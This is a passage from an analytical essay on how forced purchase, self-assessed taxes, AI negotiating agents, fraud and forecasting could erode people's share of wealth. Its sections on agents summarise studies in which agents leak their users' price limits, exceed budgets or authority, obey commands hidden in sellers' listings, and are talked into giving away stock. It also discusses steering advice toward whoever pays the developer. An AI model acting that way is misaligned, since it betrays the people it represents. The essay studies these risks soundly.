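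*An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (Chang, 2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners settled with New York City between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40 per cent received more, and fewer than 10 per cent received roughly market value. Payments below 50 per cent or above 150 per cent of market value were common. Unlike earlier researchers, Chang found nothing that predicted who did well, and blamed unreliable appraisal methods.

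*An Empirical Study of Court-Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang, 2011) compared owners' claims, the city's offers and the courts' awards with estimated market value for 27 properties whose owners went to court. Every owner claimed more than market value, and many of the offers and awards were above it too. The courts usually sided with the city, whose figures were closer to the estimates. This is evidence against the idea that official buyers always underpay, though the sample is small and owners who go to court may be unusual.

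According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nicole Garnett, Guest-Blogging About Eminent Domain*, Garnett, a legal scholar, argues that her colleagues exaggerate the problem because they look at the minimum that the Constitution requires and ignore what officials do in practice to limit owners' losses. Nadler and Diamond, however, note that owners may have to pay their own legal fees and moving expenses, and that someone who has not put her home up for sale generally values it above the market price.

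One American case gives a rough idea of how much more owners can get when a buyer needs their consent. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the vehicle maker AM General needed 52 lots for a new factory in Indiana. It bought seven itself, for an average of 141 per cent of their appraised value, and the county agreed to acquire the rest, by eminent domain if necessary. The seven lots adjoined the company's existing plant, so they may have been the ones it needed most.

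Computers might help if poor appraisal is the main problem. *Advancing Computation Of Just Compensation* (2025), a law review article, proposes using AI to value property in eminent domain cases. Better valuation would bring awards closer to market value and could particularly help owners who can't afford an appraiser. In the printer's case, it would reliably produce an award of 1.0 million, which is still less than the business is worth to her.

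Democratic politics may also restrain official buyers. In *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*, Levine-Schnur and Wagner studied every expropriation in New York City over 29 years. They dispute the common assumption that local governments avoid aggressive takings only when legislators or judges stop them. A private buyer who doesn't need votes would have less reason to avoid aggressive takings.

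### Hold-outs and cheap transfer

The case for forced purchase begins with projects that need many owners to agree. If an airport needs land from 50 people, and each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting the price offered, the chance that all of them accept is about 8 per cent. Shavell (2007), in *Eminent Domain Versus Government Purchase of Land*, calls this "honest" holdout, because the owners who refuse value their land at more than the offer. Owners may also hold out strategically, each wanting to sell last because the last seller can demand a large part of the project's value.

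Shavell proves that as the number of owners grows, the chance of a successful voluntary purchase falls towards zero, even if the government makes the best possible offer. The proof assumes that raising public money has a cost, such as that of collecting taxes. The result still holds if the airport could go anywhere in a region, as long as its site must be a single connected piece of land.

The hold-out argument for forced purchase fails if the government can use scattered plots, because it can then buy from whoever is willing to sell. Fungible property can usually be bought the same way, since a buyer who wants a million dollars' worth of bonds doesn't need any particular person's bonds. So this argument, the best one for forced purchase, gives little support to using it on money, bonds and small shareholdings. Taking one small shareholding does the owner little harm, but the buyer also has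 little need to force the sale. However, a bidder who needs every share of a company does face a hold-out problem.

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, argue more generally that in disputes such as pollution, forced purchase, where the polluter pays for the harm, often works better than requiring consent, even when courts know little about the harm. If a factory must pay $60, the average damage from its smoke, it will pollute only when doing so is worth more than $60 to it, so the court doesn't need to know the factory's profits.

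Kaplow and Shavell did not recommend the same rule for people's possessions, for two reasons that Smith summarises. The first is that an object could be taken repeatedly. If its official price is $50, someone who values it at $60 may take it from an owner who values it at $75, who then takes it back, and so on. The second is that the owner and the taker often value a thing for the same reasons, in which case the taker will want it exactly when the official price is too low for the owner.

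Kaplow and Shavell had tangible objects in mind, but this second reason fits financial assets even better. A bond pays the same interest to everyone, so a buyer who is eager to take it at the official price has probably noticed that it is worth more. In *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart reply that Kaplow and Shavell compared property rules with badly designed liability rules. Ayres and Goldbart argue that, with better compensation formulas, liability rules do better than property rules in all of Kaplow and Shavell's examples.

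### Smith on information

Smith answers that such formulas require knowledge that officials lack. Owners typically know most about their property, would-be takers know less, and courts know least. The printer has found a new use for her business that the court doesn't know about, so the court values the business as an ordinary printing firm. A taker who has worked out what she is doing can buy the business, including her discovery, at that price. Owners who expect this have less reason to look for new uses.

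An official price that is right on average can still leave owners underpaid. A court might value ten printing businesses at $1.0 million each because they look alike to it, when five are worth $0.7 million and five are worth $1.3 million. A buyer who can tell them apart takes only the better five, paying $5.0 million for property worth $6.5 million. Each of those five owners loses $0.3 million.

Buyers can also influence the evidence that officials use. Smith gives the example of a shopper who judges apples by their redness, which stops being a good guide to taste once growers redden them with chemicals. If the official price of a share is its market price, a large enough trader could sell heavily to push the price down, then take other people's shares at the lower price. Adding a bonus to the price does not solve this, because owners then have a reason to exaggerate or to invite a taking.

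American law mostly follows Smith's preference. In a case he cites, a couple refused every offer from a company that wanted to move a trailer home across their land. The company crossed anyway and did almost no damage. The court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages, because compensating them only for the damage would have turned their right to refuse into a right to collect a small fee.

AI might overturn Smith's ranking of who knows most about a property. A system that has studied millions of firms may know more about the printing business than the printer does. That would weaken the economic case for leaving decisions to her, since the system might have a better use for her property. But it could also find underpriced property more reliably than any human buyer, so the owners whose property it bought would lose more.

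### Posner and Weyl's self-assessed tax

In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a tax that avoids official valuation. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) develops it into a general system of ownership. Every owner declares a price for each thing she owns and pays an annual tax on that amount. Anyone may buy the thing at the declared price at any time, and she can't refuse. If she declares too little, someone will buy it cheaply, and if she declares too much, she pays more tax. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) suggests a rate of about 5 to 10 per cent a year for most assets.

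Posner and Weyl want to remove the power that makes property a source of leverage. In their view, every owner is a small monopolist who asks too much and so blocks useful sales. The printer's voluntary sale at 1.6 million assumed that negotiations succeeded. If she had guessed wrongly and insisted on 2.0 million, the competitor would have walked away and 0.6 million of possible gain would have been lost. They apply the same reasoning to company takeovers, which often stall over the price. Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability* defends the scheme as a middle way that would make eminent domain unnecessary.

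The owner's best declaration depends on the tax rate and on how likely a buyer is. Let v be what the thing is worth to her, P the price she declares, t the tax rate, and q(P) the chance that someone willing to pay P turns up during the year. If she pays the tax whether or not she sells, her expected gain is

q(P) × (P − v) − tP

When P equals v, she doesn't mind whether she sells. For each dollar of a small price increase, she then gains q(v) on average and pays t in tax. She therefore declares more than v if q(v) is greater than t, less than v if it is smaller, and exactly v if they are equal. This fits Taiwan's experience, where owners declared their own land values and, according to Fennell, set them too low because the tax rate exceeded the risk that the government would take the land.

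Suppose that AI systems, or the people who own them, become much richer than other buyers. At first this may help the printer, because more buyers can afford her business and she can probably get a high price for it. But Posner and Weyl would set higher tax rates for kinds of property where buyers with higher valuations turn up more often. Once the rate has risen to match q(v), her best choice is to declare 1.3 million, which is what the business is worth to her. She does better than under a forced sale at 1.0 million, but a buyer who values the business at 1.9 million keeps the whole gain of 0.6 million.

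At a rate of 7 per cent, she pays $91,000 a year in tax on a declared value of $1.3 million. To keep the business from buyers who would pay $1.9 million, she must declare more than that and pay at least $133,000 a year. If richer buyers would pay $3.0 million, the tax rises to at least $210,000, even though nothing about the business has changed. The business earns her $130,000 a year, which is not enough to cover the tax.

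A higher bid does not always mean a better use. Calabresi and Melamed observed that how much someone will pay for a thing depends partly on how rich they are. Economist Tyler Cowen's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (Marginal Revolution, 2017) makes a related criticism: people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it, and the tax makes them accept the lower figure. If buyers were much richer, people with modest wealth would tend to lose the things they wanted to keep.

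Better valuation gives a buyer a second advantage. Fennell points out that each declared price works like a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price whenever the holder likes. A buyer with better information will use the option only when the owner has declared too little. The owner can protect herself by declaring more, but if she doesn't know which of her holdings she has undervalued, she has to pay extra tax on all of them.

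The rules are the same for everyone, so people could also buy from AI systems and their owners at declared prices, if they had the money. Whoever holds the most property also pays the most tax. If the state divided the revenue equally, people who had sold their businesses would receive a regular income from the new owners' taxes. They could spend or save it, but to buy back a business that gave them any control, they would again have to outbid the richest buyers and then pay tax every year at those buyers' prices.

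## Transfers that people agree to when AI agents bargain and advise

Suppose a property rule gives the printer back her veto over the sale of her business. She can then refuse any price below what she thinks the business is worth to her, but the veto doesn't protect her if she misjudges that value or settles for little more than her minimum.

The business is still worth $1.3 million to her and $1.9 million to her competitor. Suppose an AI adviser persuades her that her new line of work will soon dry up, and she comes to value the business at $1.0 million. She gladly accepts $1.1 million and ends up $0.2 million worse off than if she had kept it. Suppose instead she knows the true value, but the agent bargaining for her is much weaker than the competitor's and settles at $1.35 million. She gains $0.05 million and he gains $0.55 million, whereas an equal split would have given each of them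 $0.3 million.

She consents to both sales, and she is right to accept $1.35 million if the only alternative is no sale. Bad information can make people poorer through deals they choose. With weak bargaining, they still gain, but less than the people they deal with, and over many deals this would amount to relative disempowerment. Davidad's kind of boundary would not stop the sale at $1.35 million, because nobody has tampered with her judgement.

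### Project Deal

The most realistic test of unequal agents was an office flea market. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for one agent per person. For a week the agents listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and no human could step in.

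Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know about the difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. The other three were simulations, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent.

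Because the models were assigned to people at random and the same goods were on offer each time, Anthropic could estimate what a better agent was worth.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
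| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | No |

The mean price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13 per cent of the price to a seller and 12 per cent to a buyer. Some differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants barely noticed a difference between the deals made by Opus agents and those made by Haiku agents. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Opposite complaints could cancel out on such a scale, but another result also suggests that participants barely noticed. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred the Opus results and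 11 preferred the Haiku results. With so few people, that split is consistent with either pure guesswork or a faint awareness that one set of deals was better.

People also could not make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher orders. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that instructions affect results. Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices traded books through agents, and Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

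The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade household goods for small sums. Someone selling a house would examine the price more carefully. Newer models have also since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The price estimates may overstate bargaining skill if Opus agents were simply better at finding eager buyers and sellers willing to accept low prices. One employee's loss on the price of a bicycle was also another's gain. A gap between agents moves wealth in a consistent direction only if the same people or companies keep having the better agents.

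### Larger purchases and leaked limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and homes at real retail prices. Compared with negotiations between two copies of a strong model, a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more when buying from the strong one and received 7 to 14 per cent less when selling to it. Ordinary people buy from companies far more often than they sell to them, so the smaller figure usually applies to them, though 2 per cent of a $400,000 home is still $8,000.

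The weakest models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. When the budget was generous, some agents told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the list price. Discounts varied by up to nearly 9 percentage points depending on the budget. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with little money can only accept a low price, but agents with plenty to spend also tended to accept the first price within their budget. Savings normally help their owner hold out for a better price, but an agent that treats them as money available to spend gives in more easily because of them.

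An AI agent can weaken its user's bargaining position without accepting terms worse than her limit, by telling the other side what that limit is. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks such as disputing a medical bill or recovering a deposit. It scored them against the legal duties of human agents to be loyal, stay within their authority and keep confidences. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent broke at least one duty. Models accepted terms worse than the user's limit in 1 to 26 per cent of negotiations, but revealed the limit to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent.

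In one test, an agent asked a broadband company for a credit of $165 and added that its client would complain to the authorities if she got less than $145. She got $145, which was acceptable under her own instructions. To measure the effect of such a remark, Liu took a simple rule-based agent that captured 70 per cent of the available gain and added one sentence revealing its limit, which reduced its share to zero.

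That is a worst case, because he programmed the other side to exploit every slip, which he notes today's AI negotiators often fail to do. His models were also fairly small and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. He did not test the leading commercial models, which may be less likely to reveal secrets.

### Advice steered by whoever pays for it

A highly capable agent may still serve somebody other than its user. Suppose an AI shopping assistant is free, and sellers pay its developer $5 for each purchase it sends them. If the developer earns $100 from a typical user before she leaves, steering a purchase is profitable as long as the chance of driving her away is below 5 per cent. Project Deal's results suggest that few people would notice overpaying by a couple of dollars.

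Steering does not require a false statement. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors through businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time and third offers hardly ever, giving the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This bias does no harm when the offers are equally good, but a platform that decides whose offer arrives first could direct most purchases to whoever pays for the position, and the user would see only a reasonable deal. That is an inference from the bias, since the simulation had no paid placement.

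Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often led them to send all their payments to the business that wrote them. Better models therefore seem to resist manipulation by outside sellers, but this doesn't protect customers from the company that runs the model, which can write a seller's preferences into the model's instructions.

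Online advertising gives some idea of how companies handle this conflict. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has collected press investigations into scam advertising on Meta's social networks. According to one, Meta told staff not to take any action that would threaten more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. According to another, an advertiser could collect up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before Meta banned it. These reports concern advertising, and an AI developer that charges users a subscription has less reason to behave this way.

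Steered investment advice could reduce people's leverage without costing them any money at first. Suppose an assistant recommends that a woman exchange her shares in 30 companies for units in a fund that holds the same shares. The price is fair, the income is the same and she has less paperwork, so she agrees. The fund manager now holds the votes attached to those shares. If fund managers pay for such recommendations, control rights could move from millions of small holders to a few fund managers, even though every holder agreed to the exchange and lost no money in it.

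### Deception and fraud

Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, probably because so many of these complaints concerned investments.

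The true share is almost certainly higher than 4 per cent, because people can only report that AI was used if they know it was, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not. Scammers use language models to hold thousands of conversations at once, and they use fake videos of celebrities or company heads to recommend investments. But a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it.

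The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which keeps a separate count, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before. Its total probably overlaps with the FBI's, because it collects reports from other government agencies as well as from the public. Most victims never report fraud, and according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency thinks the full cost in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion.

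*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports an unofficial estimate from the Consumer Federation of America that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from those enabled by AI. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, but the estimate builds on the FBI's data, so it adds little independent evidence about how much of the fraud involves AI.

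Victims make many of these transfers themselves, and much of this money leaves that way. In a common imposter scam, a message that seems to come from a bank warns the customer that her account is in danger, and she moves her money to "protect" it. The FTC says that these losses are often limited only by how much people have. Patty Hsue, an FTC official, told Quartz (2026) that victims empty their bank and retirement accounts. These accounts hold the liquid savings that give people leverage.

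A rule that an AI system must obtain the owner's consent does not stop this kind of fraud, because the owner gives the bank a valid instruction. The law does not regard consent obtained by fraud as real, but victims still have to get the money back. The FTC won $1.8 billion in redress for consumers in its 2025 financial year, about a ninth of the losses people reported to it in 2025.

Most of the stolen money goes to other people. The FBI says that organised criminals in South-East Asia run many of the cryptocurrency scams and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. Such fraud destroys its victims' bargaining power without reducing the share of wealth that humans own. That share would fall if AI systems kept the proceeds, but the official figures show no sign of this.

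### Standing permissions

People who use agents to save time will not want to approve every purchase, so they will give a standing permission, such as "keep the house supplied for under $200 a week" or "rebalance my portfolio when you think it wise". The user consents once to a general rule, and the agent decides what falls under it.

Asking users for approval more often helps less than one might expect. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic writes that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding tool can now show the user a whole plan to edit and approve before any work begins. This suits a programming task, which has a definite end, better than it suits managing a portfolio, because nobody can list next year's trades in advance.

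The agent also has to infer what its user would want. In Project Swap, agents that had chatted with their users for five minutes agreed with them on which of two books they preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had.

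An agent may also exceed its permission, or fail to notice that the permission has changed. Liu gave each agent a range of terms that it could accept only after asking. Depending on the model, agents accepted such terms without asking, or shared a protected document without approval, in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations. In some tests the user tightened her limit halfway through, and 13 per cent of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. A software check on binding steps removed nearly all unauthorised agreements for the one model he tried it on. The check did not stop that model from giving away secrets, which the model does in ordinary messages.

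Other people can exploit a standing permission too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a small shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The journalists, who were trying to cause trouble, talked it into giving away all of its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. People who stood to profit would have a reason to try the same with an agent in charge of someone's savings.

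The case for letting agents act alone is that human supervision reduces the gains from trade. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the chips differently. In one game an AI adviser suggested trades, in another a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third the player could let a delegate trade for them. All three used the same model. Only the games with delegates produced significantly larger total gains, because in the others people altered or ignored good suggestions. Even so, 44 per cent of players liked the adviser best, and only 19 per cent preferred the delegate.

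Sellers may also lose sales by supervising their agents. If agents keep favouring the first offer, a seller who wants to approve each offer before it goes out will usually lose to one who lets her agent answer at once. People might then grant standing permissions they would rather not give, because they would otherwise sell very little.

### Representation for people who had none

Large institutions already have professional negotiators, such as a hospital's billing department or a landlord's lawyer, while patients and tenants usually deal with them alone. Even a mediocre agent may help these people. An agent that could contest an official valuation for a few dollars would remove much of the disadvantage that Munch found among owners of cheap property in Chicago, and would most help people with the least at stake.

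Agents also make more trades possible. The employees in Project Deal sold things that had been sitting in cupboards, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. In the chip-trading experiment, players without an agent gained 21.6 per cent more when others in their group used a delegate, because the delegates proposed better trades. But every player in a group had access to the same model, so the experiment did not test what happens when one side has a better model.

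In the Microsoft simulation, agents based on leading models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search engine showed them the three most suitable businesses. With an ordinary search engine, they still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest place with the right menu. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

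Agents might also reduce fraud. A model that ignores invented awards and reviews, as Sonnet 4.5 did, could warn its user about a fake investment platform before she sends any money. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with poor agents will lose to people with good ones, but argues that agents could greatly weaken the power online platforms now have over their users. It leaves open whether the new inequality would be worse than the existing one.

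### Which way the money would flow

A person can gain from AI agents and still fall behind the company she bargains with. Suppose a customer and a company create a gain of 100 and split it equally. Agents then find better matches and raise the gain to 140, but the company's agent is stronger, so the customer's share drops to 40 per cent. She now gets 56, up from 50, while the company gets 84. Any share above about 36 per cent leaves her better off than before, but she needs half to keep pace with the company.

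The experiments do not show which case is more likely. Project Deal measured how much people lost by having weaker agents, as a fraction of the price, while the chip-trading study measured how much delegates increased the gains from trade, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other.

The terms people agree to will depend heavily on whether the gap in skill between their agents closes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making terms in up to 22 per cent of their deals. The middle group did so in less than 1 per cent, and the strongest never did. Such losses may therefore disappear as cheap models improve. But how the gain is divided depends on relative skill, so a company that can run a better model, or run the same one for longer, could keep an advantage even when every agent is competent.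 If extra skill eventually stops affecting the price, a cheap agent will be nearly as good as an expensive one.

Market design could make bargaining skill matter less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that technical standards now let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but no standard determines who gets something that many agents want. Stock exchanges and auction houses have rules for this. A market that collected offers for a minute before comparing them would remove the advantage of answering first, and an auction with a single price for everyone would leave little to haggle over. Such rules suit standard goods and shares much better than the sale of a printing business.

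The other main factor is whom the agent serves. If users pay for their agents and the agents owe them a duty of loyalty, which the law could impose, better models should mostly help their users. If sellers pay, better models will be better at steering users. Competition between developers would normally punish bad agents, but only if customers can tell which ones are bad. Anthropic could measure the gap between Opus and Haiku because it ran the same market four times with different models, whereas someone who sells a bicycle once never learns what another agent would have got for it.

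## How small losses reduce the human share of wealth

Suppose a woman owns $500,000 and buys and sells $100,000 worth of property each year. If weak bargaining or slanted advice costs her 5 per cent on every deal, she loses $5,000 a year, or 1 per cent of her wealth, to whoever is on the other side. If everyone's property otherwise grows at the same rate, her share of all wealth after n years is 0.99^n of what it was. It falls to half after about 69 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99).

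Whether she gets poorer in the meantime depends on growth. In a stagnant economy she would lose half her money. Suppose instead that total wealth grows by 20 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained, and human holdings grow by 18 per cent. The human share then shrinks by about 1.7 per cent a year and halves in about 41 years, while the holdings grow nearly 900-fold. If total wealth grew by 3 per cent a year and human holdings by 1 per cent, the share would halve in 35 years and the holdings would grow by only 42 per cent.

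A steady loss takes people's share of wealth towards zero only if nothing flows back to them, as these calculations assume. If people lose a fraction l of their holdings each year and receive a fraction r of the other owners' holdings through taxes or wages, their share settles at r/(l + r). If l is 1 per cent and r is 0.25 per cent, their share settles at 20 per cent.

### Why people might not notice

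Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth to hide the decline. A bank statement would not show it either, because it gives a balance rather than a fraction of the world's wealth. Even someone who tracked her share would have trouble telling a steady loss from bad luck. Suppose her return falls short of total growth by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After n years, the uncertainty in the average shortfall is 10/√n points. She can be reasonably confident that the shortfall is real once this falls to 1 point, which takes 100 years. By then, at the growth rates above, she would have lost more than 80 per cent of her share.

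Stocks made up a record 33 per cent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The rally in AI companies has therefore enriched Americans more than a rally usually would, which makes small losses in the human share of wealth seem less urgent. But little of this gain goes to the poorer half of households, which held 1.1 per cent of stocks and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

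The official statistics would not show a shift of wealth from humans to AI systems either. The Federal Reserve reports how household wealth is split between richer and poorer households, and those shares add up to 100 per cent no matter how much property belongs to non-households.

### The landed aristocracy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues against the expectation that humanity will keep control of an automated economy by owning its capital, much as a landlord lives on rent. Its counterexample is the landed aristocracies, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The new industries needed enormous investment in canals, railways and factories, yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracies had become minor players or irrelevant, even in many countries without violent upheaval.

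One reason was that capital changed from mostly farmland, whose yield was well known and varied little, to factories. Factories were riskier, but they paid much better and their owners could keep building more, so industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. Beren expects AI to create new forms of capital too, perhaps including computing power and AI systems themselves. Owners of today's capital may be slow to switch, because switching is costly and the new assets are hard to understand.

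The landowners also failed to capture the value others created on their land. Suppose a field earns a tenant farmer £50 a year after he has fed his family. A landlord who knows farming can charge him nearly all of it, especially if he has nowhere else to go. A mill owner could earn £500 on the same field, but the landlord doesn't know this, and other landlords nearby have fields to let. She charges him £60, and he puts the remaining £440 towards a second mill.

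An AI agent allowed to own property could borrow human capital at the going rate and keep whatever it earned above that rate. Beren calls this value leakage. To prevent it, the owners of capital would have to act as a monopoly and know what each borrower could pay, which is hardest when technology is changing fast.

Beren argues that if incumbents lose even 1 per cent of value to newcomers in each round, their share will decline geometrically, and he guesses that today's incumbents capture less than half of new value. His conclusion depends heavily on whether the percentage refers to all wealth or only to growth. The table shows how long the incumbents' share takes to halve if they keep everything they already own but lose part of the growth.

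| Part of growth that incumbents capture | Years to halve, total growth 5% a year | Years to halve, total growth 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,455 | 416 |
| 90% | 145 | 41 |
| 50% | 29 | 8 |

A leak of 1 per cent of growth is therefore almost harmless over any period people plan for, while a leak of half of growth would remove most of the incumbents' share within a generation if growth were fast. The table also supports Beren's claim that newcomers replace incumbents sooner when the economy grows faster.

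Beren expects most people to live much better during a transition lasting decades or centuries, and he thinks human political power will outlast human economic power.

### Rich heirs and loyal agents

Readers of the essay disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example seems to show that owning capital works. Another replied that this holds only for groups such as the British peerage, which had 322 English and Scottish members in 1707, whereas all of Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century. Most of their descendants do not live on rents from land.

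The two sides are partly talking about different things, absolute wealth and relative power. A duke's heir can be richer than his ancestor in every material respect while dukes as a class own a much smaller share of the country. The surviving fortunes are evidence that a careful owner can avoid absolute loss during an economic revolution, which matters to anyone deciding whether to save. But they don't show that the owners kept their relative power, which Beren denies.

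The comparison has other weaknesses. Some aristocrats became industrialists and did very well. In many countries aristocrats lost their land in revolutions, and we can learn little from those cases about owners whose property rights survive. The winners were also human, so the human share of wealth did not change.

A commenter raised a more technical objection, asking what would happen if AI systems were reliably loyal to their owners and as capable as disloyal ones. Owners would then have no information disadvantage, because their agents would understand the new economy as well as anyone else's. In the historical case, aristocrats with 90 per cent of the capital would also have had 90 per cent of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, and the landlord's agent would have told her what the field was worth to a mill owner.

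It seems right that loyal AI systems can preserve their owners' shares of wealth, but the conditions are demanding. If loyal systems are even slightly slower or more expensive than the rest, their owners fall behind at a compound rate. Ordinary owners also need agents as good as those of rich owners, because in the experiments with bargaining agents, stronger models took money from weaker ones. Even perfect loyalty only preserves existing shares, so people who own nothing still own nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a prediction of this kind, in which everyone has equally good AI advisers, earns the same return and stays at the same place in the wealth distribution forever.

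### Losing to better forecasters

People can also lose their share in a fair market, with no monopoly or hidden information, if others predict the future better. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders, the market drives out those who make inaccurate predictions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalised the result. It holds when markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. Attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives in the end.

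In a simple case from Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), traders bet in each round both that an event will happen and that it won't. A trader whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth divides her money between the two bets in proportion to how likely she thinks each outcome is.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6. One trader believes it is 0.5, the other correctly believes it is 0.6, and each has $100. The first bets $50 on the event and $50 against it, while the second bets $60 on it and $40 against it. Each trader then receives a share of the total $200 in proportion to their bet on the outcome that occurred.

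- If the event happens, she receives 50/110 of the pool, or about $91, and he receives $109. Her wealth relative to his falls by a factor of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.
- If it does not happen, she receives 50/90 of the pool, or about $111, and he receives $89. Her relative wealth rises by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

The same two factors apply in every later round, whatever each trader owns by then. The average change in the logarithm of her relative wealth is

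0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.0201

so her relative wealth halves on average in ln 2 / 0.0201 rounds, or about 34. Since they began as equals, her share of their joint wealth falls from a half to a third. After 100 rounds in which the event happens 60 times, she has about 13 per cent as much as he does.

Luck hides much of this. After 34 rounds she still has about a one in four chance of being ahead, and if she is, she might reasonably think that she is the better forecaster.

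Patience can make up for poor forecasting. Blume and Easley rank traders by a survival index, which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of the error in their beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually sees their share of wealth shrink toward zero. Her error is 0.0201, so if he saves 95 per cent of his wealth in each round, she can keep up by saving about 96.9 per cent of hers. That leaves her about 3.1 per cent of her wealth to consume each round, compared with 5 per cent for him.

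The theorem does not establish that AI systems that forecast better than people would end up with all the wealth, because it assumes complete markets. Real markets are incomplete, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how the result can then fail. If some traders are wildly optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that rational traders choose to spend now, save too little and eventually lose their share of the wealth.

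The proof also assumes that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley warn in *The Market Organism* that their conclusions may fail if output grows too quickly, which many people expect advanced AI to cause. The losing trader in the example also never changes her forecast, though she could stop losing by adopting the market price, which moves towards 0.6 as the better forecaster gets richer.

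### Holding the whole market

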